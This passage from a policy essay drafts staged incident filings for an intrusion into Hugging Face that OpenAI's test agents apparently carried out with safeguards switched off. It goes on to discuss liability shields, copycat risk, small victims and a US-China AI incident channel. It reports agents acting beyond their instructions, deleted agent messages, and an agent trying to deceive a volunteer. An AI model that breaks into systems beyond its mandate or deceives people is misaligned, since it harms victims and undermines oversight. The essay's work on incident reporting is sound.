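These rules can be combined into three filings. The first, due within 24 hours, would go to the authorities in confidence because the victim may still be removing the intruder. The authorities would then pass the technical details to large developers. The filings at 72 hours and 30 days would each have a public summary and a confidential annex. In the outline below, Hugging Face's clock starts on 13 July, the day of the intruder's last recorded action. This is an assumption, since its staff may have understood what was happening earlier or later. OpenAI's clock starts on 20 July, when it found the stolen credentials.

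| Filing | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI, the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14 July. An intruder used stolen credentials and reached internal datasets. Unlawful act suspected. AI agent suspected, operator unknown, direction by a person unknown. Logs preserved. | 21 July. Its agents held Hugging Face credentials and almost certainly broke in during a hacking test. Staff report giving no such instruction. Hijacking by an outsider not yet checked. Test stopped, models and logs preserved. |
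| 72 hours | 16 July. An AI agent carried out the intrusion, nearly certain. Model and operator unknown. Intent undetermined, with a criminal more likely than an escaped test, low confidence. Users should replace their keys. Developers should check agent runs from 9 to 13 July. | 23 July. Names of the models, including one unreleased research prototype. Safeguards switched off for the test. Systems reached. Other places where the same models run with similar tools. Agents' messages deleted after the 4 July outage. Purpose undetermined. |
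| 30 days | 12 August. Timeline of about 17,600 actions. Why the early warnings did not reach staff. Modal itself not hacked. Agents' instructions still unknown to the victim. | 19 August. Timeline from the first warning signs in late May. Result of the search for hijacking. What outside observers have examined. Each explanation of the agents' purpose, with the evidence for and against it. |

Both companies eventually published much of this, so the rules would mostly have changed the timing and wording. Hugging Face would have asked other developers to check their tests. OpenAI would have described the research model correctly the first time, without calling it "pre-release". It would also have left the agents' purpose open in July, with no explanation to revise later.

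Readers have to take the developer's column on trust in a way they don't the victim's. Only OpenAI could say on 21 July that its staff had not instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The outline therefore attributes that statement to the staff, and it would remain unverified until an observer had read the agents' instructions.

### Lawsuits, imitators and small victims

Companies may report less if they fear that a report will be used against them. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company admitted the intrusion. Other fields protect the report but not the conduct it describes. American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, and the FAA generally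 waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it there within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

An AI law could likewise bar victims from using a filing as evidence while leaving them free to sue over what happened. That protection needs to come with a real penalty for failing to report. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for companies with revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York will allow $3 million for repeated violations. Employees may be a stronger check, because SB 53 protects staff who handle these risks if they report violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

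Early notice may also help imitators. According to the law firm's note, the intruder got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's servers processed it. Other sites that accept datasets needed to know that, but the same details could help another attacker. Eurasia Review suggests sending the technical details to regulators and affected operators in confidence and publishing a summary of the scope and consequences. For an unfixed flaw, such as the one in the software utility that OpenAI's agents used, the utility's maker should hear first, and the public summary should wait for the repair or a fixed date. The date matters because fear of copycats can delay publication for years, as it did when the salmonella investigators in Oregon kept their findings out of the journals for more than a decade.

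Small victims have less evidence to work with. Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions and hired forensic specialists, while the volunteer whom the British institute's agent tried to deceive had only the messages it sent him. He couldn't have said within 24 hours whether he was dealing with an AI agent, and the rules shouldn't require him to. He would need to report only what happened and when, and attach copies of the messages. Developers could then compare his report with their own records.

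California's portal already accepts reports from the public. But the law requires the office to review developers' reports and only permits it to review everyone else's, so an official could leave the volunteer's report unread. Under NIS2, national authorities or their incident response teams must reply to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and give guidance if the organisation asks for it. An American equivalent would need money for forensic staff. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and it could add the cost of this service.

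### The channel between Washington and Beijing

New York's law and the EU's AI Act can both apply to developers based abroad, but a regulator would struggle to get a Chinese company's logs without Beijing's help. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned another exchange by November. Neither government appears to have announced any use of the channel yet or published a definition of the incidents it covers.

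In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" let a government report an incident without attributing it to anyone. An American official could use the AI channel in the same way, to tell China that an agent apparently operating from there was inside a company's network, that the United States had not determined whether anyone intended this, and that it would like China to check.

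China's government might not know the answer, since the logs would belong to a company that might be as unaware as OpenAI was. Officials could acknowledge the message and say which companies they were asking and when they would answer, instead of issuing a quick denial. If the agent used an open-weight Chinese model on a computer in another country, Chinese officials would probably have nothing to find, and they should say that too.

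The channel also works only if the other side answers. On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China declined the call.
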